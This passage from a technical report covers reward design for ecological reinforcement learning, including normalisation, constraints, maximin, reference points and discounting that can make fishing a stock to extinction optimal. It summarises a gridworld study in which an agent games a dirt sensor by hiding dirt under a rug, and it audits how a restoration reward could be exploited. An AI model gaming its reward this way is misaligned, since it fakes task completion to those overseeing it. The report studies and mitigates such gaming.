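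The scale of the biodiversity term is also uncertain. The study's text describes the term as an average, but the printed formula adds up the species in each category without dividing by their number. A calculation made for this reference shows that the difference is large. In the mostly-carbon setting, which weights carbon at 0.4 and biodiversity at 0.1, one more percentage point of recovered carbon adds 0.004 to the reward. If the biodiversity term is a sum, the policy can earn the same 0.004 by bringing a further 7.6 per cent of one Critically Endangered species' population into restored cells. If it is an average and the landscape has 30 such species, the policy would have to bring in the entire populations of more than two of them. The public code would show which version the researchers ran.

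The two terms also build up differently over time. As printed, the biodiversity term counts the current share at every step, so cells restored in the first year add to the score in all 30 years. Suppose the carbon fraction and the biodiversity term both rise steadily from 0 to 0.3 over the run. Before weighting, biodiversity then contributes 4.65. Carbon contributes 0.3 if each step counts only new carbon, or 2.4 if the printed formula is taken literally. Equal weights would favour biodiversity either way.

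This affects how to read the study's main conclusion, that "low-to-moderate consideration of biodiversity" brings large benefits for threatened species with a small loss of carbon. The trade-off doesn't depend on what the weights mean, because some of the simulated plans did help most of the species while giving up little carbon. But a weight of 0.1 may not have been low, and a planner who copied it for a landscape with 50 species or a run of ten years could get a very different balance between carbon and species.

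### Putting the terms on a common scale

The standard remedy is to normalise the terms, converting them to a common scale before weighting them. Most of the methods come from robotics, control and language models, and none of those below was tested on an ecological problem in the work cited here.

One option is to rescale each return so that the worst value seen in training becomes 0 and the best becomes 1, as in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026). This is easy to explain but sensitive to extreme runs. If a fishery's yield is between 80 and 100 in every run except one, where the stock collapses and the yield is zero, the ordinary runs all score between 0.8 and 1, and the differences between them have a fifth of the influence they would have had without the collapse. *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement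 Learning* (2023) describes a similar problem with robots that fell over and received a huge penalty. Its preferred solution was to subtract the median and divide by the interquartile range, which is the spread of the middle half of the runs. A few disasters barely change either figure, though a policy that causes a collapse still gets a very low score.

Rewards can also be scaled against a specialist, meaning a policy trained on a single reward. *MORAL* (2022) divides each reward by its specialist's return, so a score of 1 means doing about as well as the specialist. CAPTAIN's carbon term similarly divides by the carbon that disturbance removed.

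Researchers disagree over whether to rescale each term separately. Some training methods add the terms first and then rescale the total. *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control* (2026) cites an earlier finding that each term then counts in proportion to its weight times its standard deviation, $w_i\sigma_i$. With equal weights, a term with a standard deviation of 0.10 has five times the influence of one with 0.02. The earlier work therefore recommended dividing each term by its own standard deviation. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) does this using a small sample of its training data, then doubles the highest-priority term. This at least keeps the correction for scale separate from the choice of priorities.

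But the 2026 control paper argues against this remedy when the goals are already in comparable units. The spread of each term depends on the current policy, so dividing by it changes the agreed trade-off by an amount nobody chose, and changes it again as the policy learns. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) likewise scales all the terms by the same factor to preserve their proportions.

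The two sides use the word "weight" for different things. If a government has agreed to pay a set price per tonne of carbon and per hectare of wetland, the weights are prices, and rescaling each term separately would distort them. If the terms are unrelated indices, their original proportions reflect only how each was measured, so there is nothing to preserve. For ecological rewards, it seems safest to choose a reference range for each goal before training, keep it fixed, and report the exchange rate between goals in units that people can judge.

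In CAPTAIN's results, for example, carbon gain differs by about 13 percentage points between the carbon-only and biodiversity-only policies, and the proportion of species with a lower extinction risk differs by about 45. If a designer rescaled both ranges to run from 0 to 1 and weighted them equally, one point of carbon gain would be worth a lower extinction risk for about 3.5% of species, or about 17 of the 500. A planning committee could discuss whether a point of carbon gain is worth that many species, which it can't sensibly do with the weights "0.25 and 0.25".

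*Using artificial intelligence to optimize ecological restoration for climate and biodiversity* also works out an exchange rate between carbon and biodiversity credits. The researchers set the carbon credit price so that the carbon-only plan exactly covered its costs. At that price, the mostly-carbon plan lost about 10 per cent and the biodiversity-only plan about 50 per cent. They then defined a biodiversity credit as one species moving out of the threatened categories, and calculated the credit price each plan would need to match the carbon-only one. The mostly-carbon plan needed a price of about one carbon credit (the paper gives both 0.8 and 1.2), and the others needed 2.6 to 3.5. The simulated carbon has arbitrary units, so these ratios can't serve as real prices, but the method would work with real units.

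Weights can also apply to people's preferences. In their proposal to add local preferences to CAPTAIN, Silvestro and colleagues multiply the feedback term by an adjustable factor, and consider giving extra weight to groups that are vulnerable or that conservation has displaced. They warn that a weighted average of conflicting wishes may produce a plan that satisfies none of the groups. If hunters need the upper valley kept open and farmers need the lower valley, closing half of each may score well on average but leave both groups unable to make a living.

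### An audit of the biodiversity term

A term can reward the wrong thing even when its weight is sensible. The following analysis of CAPTAIN's biodiversity term is this report's own, based on the published formulas. The CAPTAIN study reports no case of a policy exploiting the term.

Because the score uses the share of a species' plants that are inside restored cells, it can rise when plants outside those cells are lost. Suppose a species has 100 plants inside restored cells and 400 outside, so its share is 0.2. If the outside population falls to 100, the share rises to 0.5, although the species has shrunk from 500 plants to 200. For a Critically Endangered species, the contribution to the printed sum would rise from 0.106 to 0.264.

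The study's simulator prevents a policy from doing this deliberately. The agent can only restore cells, and restoring a cell removes disturbance without moving it elsewhere. Seeds that spread from a restored cell only add plants to other cells. Each simulated landscape also settled into equilibrium before restoration began, so the outside populations weren't already declining.

A more realistic simulator could open the loophole. When a project restores farmland, the farmers may clear land elsewhere. If the simulator included this, a policy could raise a species' share by restoring cells whose farmers would then clear land in the rest of its habitat. A decline caused by climate change would also raise the share, so the policy would be rewarded for a decline it didn't cause.

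Even when the agent can only restore, a problem remains because every plant already growing in a cell counts as part of the restored population as soon as the policy restores that cell. A cell with almost no disturbance may hold many rare plants, and restoring it does almost nothing for them but immediately raises the restored share of their population. Such cells are also cheap, because the simulator ties cost to disturbance. Choosing them is like designating remote land that nobody wanted to clear. The policies can't have relied entirely on such cells, since even the biodiversity-only policy gained 11 per cent in carbon, and the Atlantic Forest selections included expensive cells. How much this flaw influenced the choice of cells is unknown.

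The study's main measure of success would not reveal the problem. The simulator lowers a species' extinction risk when the species occupies enough restored cells relative to its natural range. A Critically Endangered species moves to Endangered at 10 per cent of its range and to Vulnerable at 25 per cent, provided its overall range has not shrunk much. The rule counts every cell where the species is present, however few plants the cell contains, and an intact cell counts as much as a recovered one. The figure of 71 to 76 per cent therefore partly measures what the optimiser was already rewarded for. Comparing each threatened species' total population with its starting level would be a more independent test.

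Taking the risk weights from the current category also means that the reward can fall when a species recovers. Under the printed sum, a Critically Endangered species with half of its population in restored cells contributes 0.264, but only 0.033 if it recovers to Near Threatened with the same share. Averaging within categories would change the size of this effect, and could reverse it when a category loses its last species and gets the maximum score. Extinction risk fell widely under the policies with a biodiversity weight, so the penalty evidently didn't stop species from recovering. Using each species' initial category throughout the run would remove the penalty.

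A fixed denominator can repair the ratio, as it can the protected-forest percentage. The term could divide the number of a species' plants in all cells by the number the landscape would hold without disturbance. If that second number were 1,000, the fall from 500 plants to 200 would lower the score from 0.5 to 0.2, and restoring an intact cell would add nothing. CAPTAIN's carbon term already counts every cell against a natural baseline, and the simulator calculates natural limits for every species. In a real landscape, somebody would have to estimate the baseline, with the same risk of a badly chosen target as in the credit schemes. *The 30 by 30 biodiversity commitment and financial disclosure* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, used a simpler method and subtracted reward according to the number of extinct or threatened species. That removes the ratio, but the result would still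 depend on how the simulator classifies species as threatened.

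## Limits, minimum levels and worst-case rules instead of weights

In a reward such as the restoration planner's, changing the weights moves the policy along the Pareto front, but some plans on the front can't be reached this way. Suppose a planner can choose among three plans for one landscape, each scored from 0 to 1 on carbon and on biodiversity. Plan A scores (1.0, 0.1), plan B (0.1, 1.0) and plan C (0.5, 0.5). None dominates another. Many people would choose C, because A and B each achieve very little on one goal.

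Plan C never has the highest weighted sum, whatever the weights. If carbon has weight $w$ and biodiversity has weight $1-w$, plan A scores $0.1 + 0.9w$, plan B scores $1 - 0.9w$ and plan C scores 0.5. The scores of A and B add up to 1.1, so at least one of them is 0.55 or higher, which is more than C's score.

Several other rules do select C. A minimum of 0.4 on both goals excludes A and B. Multiplying the two scores gives 0.1 each for A and B, and 0.25 for C. Maximin, which ranks plans by their worst score, gives 0.1 each for A and B, and 0.5 for C.

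### Averages and single outcomes

Suppose the planner may also toss a coin to choose between A and B. The average result is (0.55, 0.55), which beats C on both goals. But any single toss leaves the landscape with either almost no biodiversity or almost no carbon.

| Rule | A | B | C | Coin toss: rule applied to the average | Coin toss: rule applied to each outcome, then averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
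| Equal weights | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Product | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Maximin | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Floor of 0.4 on both | fails | fails | passes | passes | always fails |

Let $\mathbf{G}$ be the vector of returns from one run and $u$ the rule that turns it into a single number. The designer can maximise either of these:

$$u\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}]\big) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[u(\mathbf{G})\big]$$

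A rule can be applied to the average outcome or to each outcome separately. For a weighted sum, the two methods give the same result. In *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) recommend applying the rule to the average when people care about the average over many runs, and to each outcome when they care about each run. An agency with a thousand similar ponds might be content to manage half of them for newts and half for fish. An agency with one large lake gets only one outcome, so it should normally apply the rule to each possible outcome.

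A policy that makes no random choices can produce the same spread of outcomes as a coin flip if the weather in the first few years determines which goal it ends up serving.

### What a single reward cannot express

It would be convenient to find one ordinary reward with the same effect as a floor or a maximin rule, since any standard training method could then use it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved that this is usually impossible. They considered rewards that are scalar, meaning a single number, and Markovian, meaning that the number depends only on the current state and action. Let $J_i$ be a policy's expected return on goal $i$. If some scalar Markovian reward ranks all policies in the same order as a rule that combines $J_1, \dots, J_k$, then a weighted sum does so too:

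$$R(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i R_i(s,a)$$

A single reward can therefore reproduce only rules that amount to fixed weights. The proof excludes ranking the goals by priority, maximising the worst-scoring goal (maximin), counting how many goals reach a threshold, and maximising one goal subject to a floor on another. The exceptions are cases where the rule makes no difference, such as a floor that every policy already meets.

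The result applies when the reward must rank all policies correctly. Making a single known policy the best is easier. If the designer already knows which action the policy should take in every state, a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for any other is enough, but then there is no need for training. Skalse and Abate require the full ranking because training on a complex problem rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank imperfect ones correctly.

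Non-linear rules are difficult partly because the agent may need to remember its past rewards. Suppose an agent can earn one point of carbon or one point of biodiversity at each step and must keep the two totals level. Its best action depends on what it has earned so far, but a Markovian reward always has a best policy that ignores the past. Standard algorithms also struggle because they rely on adding future rewards to past ones, which doesn't work under a non-linear rule. Vamplew and colleagues describe solving this by adding the rewards already received to the state.

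This remedy is fairly simple in many ecological simulators. If the state records the carbon and the populations in the landscape, the reward can be zero until the final year and then equal the lower of the two scores. This reward is a single number that depends only on the state, and it scores each outcome separately. It doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns rules that combine averages and assumes the state can't be enlarged. The disadvantage is that learning is slow, because the policy gets feedback only once in a run of perhaps 30 years.

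Skalse and Abate found similar limits for two other kinds of aim. One is caution about risk, such as preferring a certain 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing. The other concerns what an agent could do, whether or not it ever does it, such as always being able to return to its starting state. A requirement that managers always be able to restore a wetland to its present condition has the same form.

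### Limits enforced by a multiplier

Fishery managers might want the largest catch that keeps the chance of breaching a stock limit under 5 per cent. With $h_t$ as the catch in year $t$, the problem is:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t h_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\text{breach}) \le 0.05$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, and a breach means that the stock falls below the limit at any time during the run. The 5 per cent is only an illustration. The usual method moves the limit into the objective with a Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda$, which acts as an adjustable penalty:

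$$L(\pi, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t h_t\Big] - \lambda\,\big(P(\text{breach}) - 0.05\big)$$

The program trains a policy with a starting value of $\lambda$ and counts breaches in simulated runs. If 12 per cent of the runs breach the limit, it raises $\lambda$ and trains further. If only 1 per cent do, it lowers $\lambda$, because the policy is giving up catch for more safety than required. The program applies the penalty by subtracting $\lambda$ from the reward the first time the stock falls below the limit, so the state has to record whether this has happened.

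The final $\lambda$ is an exchange rate between catch and breaches, just like a weight, but training finds it. People choose the limit instead, which is easier to judge. Conservation planners already use such limits. Dujardin and Chadès (2016), in *Solving multi-objective optimization problems in conservation with the reference point method*, note that Marxan, a well-known program for designing reserves, treats its conservation targets as constraints.

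If a rule allows a 5 per cent risk of a breach, an optimiser will use the whole allowance when taking more risk brings in more fish. The trained policy's risk will then be close to 5 per cent in the simulator, and a small error in the simulated biology could put the real risk above the limit. The risk estimate is also noisy. With a true risk of 5 per cent, 100 simulated runs will typically contain between three and seven breaches. People also need to state the period the limit covers, because a small yearly risk builds up over decades.

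Counting breaches ignores their severity, so a stock one tonne below the limit counts the same as one that fishing has wiped out. After the first breach the policy has no further penalty to avoid, and it may get the highest reward by catching all the remaining fish. The designer can prevent this by penalising the depth of the shortfall every year, or by setting a limit on the average result in the worst 5 per cent of runs, known as the conditional value at risk.

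A limit on an average has the coin-toss problem. Suppose the planner wants the most carbon with average biodiversity of at least 0.4. The multiplier version scores each plan as carbon plus $\lambda$ times biodiversity. Plan A scores highest when $\lambda$ is below 1 and plan B when it is above 1, so training can switch between them and never settle on C. The best mixture uses A two-thirds of the time and B one-third. It averages 0.7 for carbon and 0.4 for biodiversity, so it meets the limit and stores more carbon than C, but two landscapes in three end up with a biodiversity score of 0.1. It works better to subtract $\lambda$ from the carbon score whenever an outcome's biodiversity is below 0.4. Plan A then scores $1 - \lambda$, B scores 0.1 and C scores 0.5, so C scores highest once $\lambda$ is above 0.5.

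### A penalty tested against specification gaming

Limits can also restrict the tricks an optimiser uses. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, tested this on a simulated robot in a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty. The robot can carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug. The proxy reward comes from a sensor that counts cells without visible dirt, so covering dirt earns as much reward as removing it. The true score, which the robot never received during training, counts deliveries to the bin.

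An agent trained on the proxy alone scored 23 out of 24 on the sensor. It delivered no dirt and used the rug twice. Osei then trained a second agent with a 2-point penalty for covering dirt and for ending a run still holding dirt. This agent also scored 23 on the sensor, but it never used the rug and delivered two of the four pieces.

The penalty has an exact meaning in this grid. When the sensor stops seeing a piece of dirt, the robot must have delivered it, covered it or kept it, so over any run:

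$$\text{proxy total} = \text{true total} + \text{number of penalised acts}$$

If a program stopped the robot after $K$ penalised acts, the true total could never fall more than $K$ below the proxy total. Osei derived this guarantee but didn't train an agent under such a cap. The experiment kept the multiplier fixed at 2, so it tested a weighted penalty rather than an enforced limit.

Demonstrations may have contributed as much to the improvement as the penalty did. Half of every training batch for the second agent came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, the program gradually overwrote these demonstrations, and the agent's results slipped back towards those of the first agent. The second agent also ended its test run still holding one piece of dirt, one of the two tricks the penalty targeted. Both agents trained on a single layout.

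The guarantee depends on the penalty covering every way of raising the proxy without doing the intended work. For an ecological reward, this would be the hardest condition to meet. Osei built the grid and knew both tricks, but a fishery regulator who wants to penalise boats for throwing unwanted fish overboard first has to observe them doing it.

### Ranked goals and the worst-off goal

Some people give one goal absolute priority, for example that no species should go extinct for the sake of timber. A lexicographic rule compares policies on the first goal and uses the second only to break ties. Exact ties are very rare when the scores are continuous, so the second goal will almost never affect the choice. With biodiversity ranked first, the rule picks plan B, and it would still pick B if a fourth plan offered (1.0, 0.999).

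Thresholds make ranking more useful. The first goal counts only up to a set level, and the second goal decides among the plans that reach it. With biodiversity first and a threshold of 0.4, B and C tie on biodiversity, and C wins on carbon. A tiny shortfall in biodiversity can still outweigh any gain in carbon, since a plan with the maximum carbon score and a biodiversity score of 0.39 loses to one with a carbon score of zero and a biodiversity score of 0.40.

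Maximin has no order of priority and maximises the lowest score:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_i J_i(\pi)$$

A worst-case rule, which maximises the lowest score, suits goals that can't replace one another, such as the survival of several species. It needs all the scores on a common scale, so the choice of reference ranges matters as much as it does for weights. The rule ignores every score above the lowest, so it ranks (0.51, 0.51) above (0.50, 1.00). It works least well when no policy can improve the lowest score. If a warming climate holds one alpine plant at 0.05, the lowest score, under every policy, then all policies tie and the rule gives no guidance on the other species.

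Soft maximin is a compromise in which low scores count for more but high scores still count for something. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas proposed a version called SFELLA, which passes each goal's score $x$ through the following function and adds the results:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \ln(1+x) & x > 0 \\ 1 - e^{-x} & x \le 0 \end{cases}$$

Zero is an acceptable level. A score 3 above it adds about 1.4, while a score 3 below it subtracts about 19, so a gain on one goal can rarely make up for a serious loss on another. In a simulated foraging task with a new resource that didn't run down, agents using SFELLA collected more of that resource than agents using an earlier function called MORE, and only slightly less of the old one. Smith and colleagues also found SFELLA useful for avoiding a problem with strict thresholds, which sometimes led agents to stop doing useful work during training because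 every action that would finish the task seemed to risk crossing the threshold.

How soft the rule is depends on the units. On a scale from 0 to 1, SFELLA gives plan C 0.81 and plans A and B 0.79, so C wins narrowly. If the designer records the same results on a scale from 0 to 0.1, the function is almost a straight line over that range, so A and B win, 0.105 to 0.098. The designer therefore has to choose the scale and the zero point as carefully as any weight.

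### Target ranges

More isn't always better in ecology. A reservoir can be too full as well as too empty, and a grassland can suffer from too many grazing animals or too few. A target range from $l$ to $u$ penalises both kinds of failure:

$$R(x) = -\max(0,\; l - x) - \max(0,\; x - u)$$

Pihlakas (2024), in *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, built a set of simulated tasks around this idea, which biologists call homeostasis in living bodies. In one task, an agent has to keep both its food and its water within limits. It loses points for too little or too much of either, and extra food doesn't make up for thirst. A simple maximiser fails because it keeps eating. In another task, which resembles a fishery, food regrows more slowly when little is left, and never returns once the agent has eaten all of it. The score counts only food, so the agent has to learn restraint from its effect on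 later meals.

Pihlakas also recommends penalties that grow faster than the deviation. With a proportional penalty, a large enough gain on an open-ended goal such as income can outweigh any breach. Steeper penalties reduce the reward only slightly for small deviations but very heavily for large ones.

Vamplew and colleagues suggest a version with a single target, $\omega$, in place of a range:

$$u = -\left|\,\omega - \sum_t \gamma^t r_t\,\right|$$

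Under this rule, collecting more than $\omega$ lowers the score. They point out that diminishing returns alone wouldn't have this effect, because an agent with only one goal would still try to maximise it. They also propose training policies for several values of $\omega$ at once, so people can compare the resulting behaviour before deciding how much is enough.

Keeping a variable within a fixed range can harm an ecosystem that needs variation. If a reward function favours keeping a river's daily flow within a narrow band, the policy will remove the floods that a floodplain forest depends on. The designer could instead set the range for a quantity measured over a longer period, such as the number of large floods in ten years.

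According to Pihlakas, specification gaming "should not be possible" in these tasks, because the scoring has several goals with diminishing returns. That assertion is about simple grids and wouldn't carry over to a field measurement. Limiting the reward for extreme values helps when a proxy is reliable in its normal range and fails beyond it, but not when the proxy is already wrong within that range. If the only water gauge in a wetland stands beside the inlet, a policy can keep the reading within limits while the far end dries out.

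### Reference points

All of these rules need someone to choose thresholds or scales before seeing what is possible. With the reference point method, people can revise their choice as they learn. The manager names a desired level $r_j$ for each goal, and the program looks for the plan whose worst result, relative to those levels, is as good as possible:

$$\max_x \left[\, \min_j c_j\big(f_j(x) - r_j\big) \;+\; \rho \sum_j c_j\big(f_j(x) - r_j\big) \right]$$

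$f_j(x)$ is plan $x$'s result on goal $j$. The factor $c_j$ is 1 divided by the gap between the best and worst possible results on that goal, which puts the goals on a common scale. The number $\rho$ is tiny and only breaks ties. If the manager asks for (0.4, 0.4), the program returns plan C. If the manager then decides carbon matters more and asks for (0.9, 0.2), it returns plan A, because A misses the biodiversity level by 0.1, while C would miss the carbon level by 0.4.

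Dujardin and Chadès tried the method on two conservation problems. The first involves two endangered species: northern abalone, a shellfish, and sea otters, which eat abalone. Each year for 20 years, the manager can introduce otters, protect abalone from poachers, control otter numbers, or split the effort between the last two. Twenty evenly spaced pairs of weights produced only four different plans, none of which did similarly well for both species. Twenty reference points produced 19 different plans, including balanced ones.

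Those extra plans probably depend on randomness. The method works with expected totals over the 20 years and lets the policy choose between actions at random, so the possible pairs of expected totals form a shape with straight edges. Weights pick out the corners, while a reference point can also pick out points on the edges between them, which a policy usually reaches by mixing actions at random. This is the same problem as the coin toss, though milder if the policy mixes from year to year instead of choosing once at the start. Before calling one of these plans balanced, a manager should check how both species fare in individual runs.

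In the second problem, the program chooses 120 cells to manage on a map of 3,600, within a budget. The five goals are to slow the flow of water across the land, store carbon and increase the numbers of each of three species. Dujardin and Chadès generated 10,000 random plans, kept the 300 that no other random plan dominated, and used each as a reference point. The resulting plans were better on every goal, by at least 27.74 per cent on average, and the program found all 300 in 84 seconds. The landscape data were also random, and random plans are easy to beat, so the test shows that the method is fast with five goals but not that it would outperform well-chosen weights.

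The method's main practical drawback is that someone has to write the problem in a form an exact solver can handle. Dujardin and Chadès provide a general version for sequential decisions, but it lists every state and action, which would be impossible for a landscape with hundreds of species.

### Computing the front and letting people choose

Designers can also compute many policies along the Pareto front and let people choose one afterwards. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) gives the example of a dam that has to supply water downstream without holding so much that it causes flooding upstream. The inflow is too small on average to meet demand, so no release rule can satisfy everyone. The example assumes only that decision-makers prefer more of each goal to less.

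Vamplew and colleagues favour this approach because it lets the system's users, rather than its engineers, make the final decision. If priorities change, users can switch to another policy without further training. But a program that builds the front by trying different sets of weights will miss plan C, no matter how many it tries.

Current learning methods also struggle with realistic problems. Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Water Management*, modelled four dams on the Nile, with water releases set every month for 20 years. The four goals were to reduce irrigation shortages in Egypt, reduce them in Sudan, keep the reservoir behind Egypt's High Aswan Dam above the level needed for power generation, and produce electricity at the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam.

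The study compared three learning methods with EMODPS, a specialised method from water management that evolves rules for releasing water over many rounds of simulation. The main measure was hypervolume, the size of the region of possible results, bounded by a fixed worst point, that at least one policy in a set matches or beats. In the three-plan example, with a worst point of (0, 0), A and B together cover an area of 0.19, and adding C raises it to 0.35.

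| Method | Hypervolume compared with EMODPS | Policies in the final set |
|---|---|---|
| EMODPS | 100% | 327 |
| GPI-LS | 68% | 41 |
| PCN | 10% | 51 |
| CAPQL | 1% | 9 |

The difference in training may explain part of the gap. EMODPS had 20,000 evaluations. If each was a full run of 240 months, it used 4.8 million simulated months, compared with 200,000 for each learning method. Osika and colleagues chose both amounts by checking when the results stopped improving, so longer training might not have helped the learners much. Anyone planning reservoir releases today has good reason to try the specialised method first.

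Choosing from a large set of policies is also a political problem. The Nile results contain 327 ways to divide benefits among Ethiopia, Sudan and Egypt, whose negotiations have stalled. No single person has the authority to pick one, but the set could still help negotiators see which demands are compatible.

### Maximising the satisfaction of the worst-served group

The 2026 proposal to train CAPTAIN on feedback from local people applies maximin to groups of people rather than to ecological goals. The software first computes a plan from biological and cost data. Local people then respond to it, and might choose between pairs of plans, mark hunting grounds or sacred sites on a map, or explain their views in words. The software turns these responses into numbers and trains again, and the cycle repeats until people find a plan acceptable.

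Besides the risk of a compromise that satisfies nobody, Silvestro and colleagues see another danger in averaging the feedback. The most vocal or digitally literate people could dominate the result, a problem known as elite capture. Adjusting the weights could correct that, but an average would still hide disagreement. The standard model for choices between pairs of plans gives each plan a score $r$ and assumes:

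$$P(\text{plan 1 preferred to plan 2}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}$$

If half of a community strongly prefers plan 1 and the other half strongly prefers plan 2, each plan wins half of the comparisons. A single model fitted to everyone then gives the plans equal scores, as if nobody cared which one went ahead.

The proposal therefore fits a separate reward to each group and trains the policy to maximise the satisfaction of the group it serves worst. Suppose one plan gives three groups satisfaction levels of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, and another gives each group 0.5. Averaging favours the first plan, 0.67 to 0.5, but maximin favours the second because its worst-served group is at 0.5 rather than 0.2. Silvestro and colleagues argue that maximin stops the software from sacrificing a minority's livelihood for a high overall score.

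The same rule lets one group block a plan that suits the others. If one plan satisfies three groups at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, and another satisfies all three at 0.21, maximin chooses the second. Two groups then lose most of what they wanted for a gain of 0.01 to the third. A group that understands the rule could also reject everything except its favourite plan. As a partial answer, the proposal's software can return a set of acceptable plans for people to debate when no plan suits everyone. Silvestro and colleagues also expect communities to want compensation for restrictions, such as a share of tourism income, and paying it may raise the lowest score more cheaply than redrawing the reserve.

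Comparing satisfaction between groups is harder. In the formula above, adding 10 to all of one group's scores doesn't change its predicted choices, so nobody can tell from the choices whether hunters at 0.4 are worse off than farmers at 0.5. Somebody has to set a common zero, perhaps each group's present situation, and that decision affects which group counts as the worst served. The list of groups also affects this. If fishers are counted as part of a larger farming community, they have no score of their own, so a worst-case rule doesn't protect them separately.

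All of this is still a proposal, with no field results. Silvestro and colleagues plan to start by having language models play local officials and community representatives. The developers would use these simulations to learn which form of feedback works best, how much of it they need before a plan changes, and what happens when the feedback is contradictory. The researchers limit this stage to calibration because the models' training data badly under-represent Indigenous knowledge. Trials with real communities would follow, using workshops or surveys in local languages. Conservation charities or similar organisations could run these as neutral facilitators.

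## Time horizons, extinction and tipping points

Besides comparing goals through weights, floors and worst-case rules, a reward function has to compare this year's catch with catches decades away. The discount factor and the length of the run determine that comparison, and a designer may choose both for technical reasons, such as faster training. Some ordinary-looking choices make fishing a stock to extinction the policy with the highest return, so the optimiser can do it without exploiting a loophole.

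### When extinction earns the highest return

Economists associate the basic result with Clark's *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species* (1973). Suppose a fish stock of size $x$ grows by $F(x) = rx(1 - x/K)$ a year, which is the logistic growth from the first section without the random variation. Suppose also that the fish sell at a constant price and cost nothing to catch.

The owner can leave one more tonne of fish in the sea or sell it now. If it stays in the sea, it adds $F'(x)$ tonnes to each year's growth, which the owner can catch and sell. If the owner sells it, the money earns the discount rate $\delta$, the yearly return available elsewhere. Leaving the tonne pays as long as $F'(x)$ is greater than $\delta$, so the best stock $x^*$ is the one at which they are equal:

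$$r\left(1 - \frac{2x^*}{K}\right) = \delta \quad\Rightarrow\quad x^* = \frac{K}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\delta}{r}\right)$$

With no discounting, the best stock is $K/2$, which gives the maximum sustainable yield. With $r = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.05$ it is $0.45K$, and the yearly catch is only 1 per cent below the maximum. Once $\delta$ reaches $r$, the best stock is zero. Even a very small stock, which has the fastest growth rate, then grows more slowly than money in the bank, so the owner does best by catching everything at once. The price of fish doesn't appear in the formula, because a higher price raises the value of present and future catches equally.

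### Discount factors in training

Reinforcement-learning software takes a discount factor $\gamma$ instead of a discount rate. With yearly steps, the discount rate is $\delta = 1/\gamma - 1$, so a discount factor of 0.9 means a discount rate of about 0.11. Under the same assumptions, any stock with a growth rate below 0.11 should be worth more harvested to extinction than conserved.

| Yearly discount factor | Discount rate | Present value of a tonne caught in 50 years | Best stock, $r = 0.5$ | Best stock, $r = 0.1$ |
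|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 605 kg | $0.49K$ | $0.45K$ |
| 0.95 | 0.053 | 77 kg | $0.45K$ | $0.24K$ |
| 0.90 | 0.111 | 5 kg | $0.39K$ | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.250 | 14 g | $0.25K$ | 0 |

A slow-growing fish stock with $r = 0.08$, a carrying capacity of 100 tonnes and a present size of 50 tonnes can supply 2 tonnes a year forever. At $\gamma = 0.9$, that supply is worth $2/(1 - 0.9) = 20$ tonnes today, while catching the whole stock now is worth 50. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the supply is worth 200 tonnes, so the fishery survives.

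How heavily a policy discounts the future also depends on the length of a time step. With monthly steps, a discount factor of 0.99 compounds to $0.99^{12} \approx 0.89$ over a year. A designer who moves from yearly to monthly decisions without changing the factor could therefore turn a sustainable policy into a destructive one.

Raising the discount factor is the obvious repair, although training usually becomes slower and less stable as it approaches 1. Another is to reward the living stock as well as the catch. If each tonne left in the sea earns $e$ points a year and each tonne landed earns 1, the same argument gives:

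$$x^* = \frac{K}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\delta - e}{r}\right)$$

For the slow-growing stock at $\gamma = 0.9$, liquidation stops being optimal once $e$ exceeds about 0.03, but a term that small barely protects the stock. The optimal stock returns to half of carrying capacity only when $e$ reaches about 0.11.

Published models often assume the value of the discount rate. For example, *Playing games against nature* (2012), a study of Pacific halibut off Alaska, fitted its population model to 33 years of data on stock, catch and effort, but assumed a discount rate of 0.05, which gives a yearly discount factor of about 0.95.

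### Costs, small stocks and random years

Assuming that fishing is free is a strong assumption, because fish usually cost more to catch as they become scarce, and a fleet may stop before it catches the last of them. Sinn (1982), in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction. Comment on Smith*, examined a well-known argument that extinction can be socially optimal for a slow-growing species and found that it depended on special assumptions about harvesting technology. When he changed only those assumptions in the model, even a very slow-growing species survived.

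Berck (1979), in *Open Access and Extinction*, concluded from a more general model that extinction depends on two population sizes, the smallest that can sustain itself and the smallest that is worth exploiting. If fishing stops being profitable while the population can still recover, the species survives. A reward that counts tonnes landed but not the cost of fishing removes this protection.

Whether extinction is optimal can also depend on the starting stock. In *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser studied benefits that don't rise in proportion to the harvest, as when a large catch pushes the price down. Under those conditions, a discount rate above the species' growth potential makes extinction optimal only if the stock is already small. Cropper later showed, in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, that if a species has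 a minimum viable population, extinction is optimal from a small enough starting stock whatever the discount rate. A discount factor close to 1 therefore may not save a badly depleted population, the kind conservation managers most need to protect.

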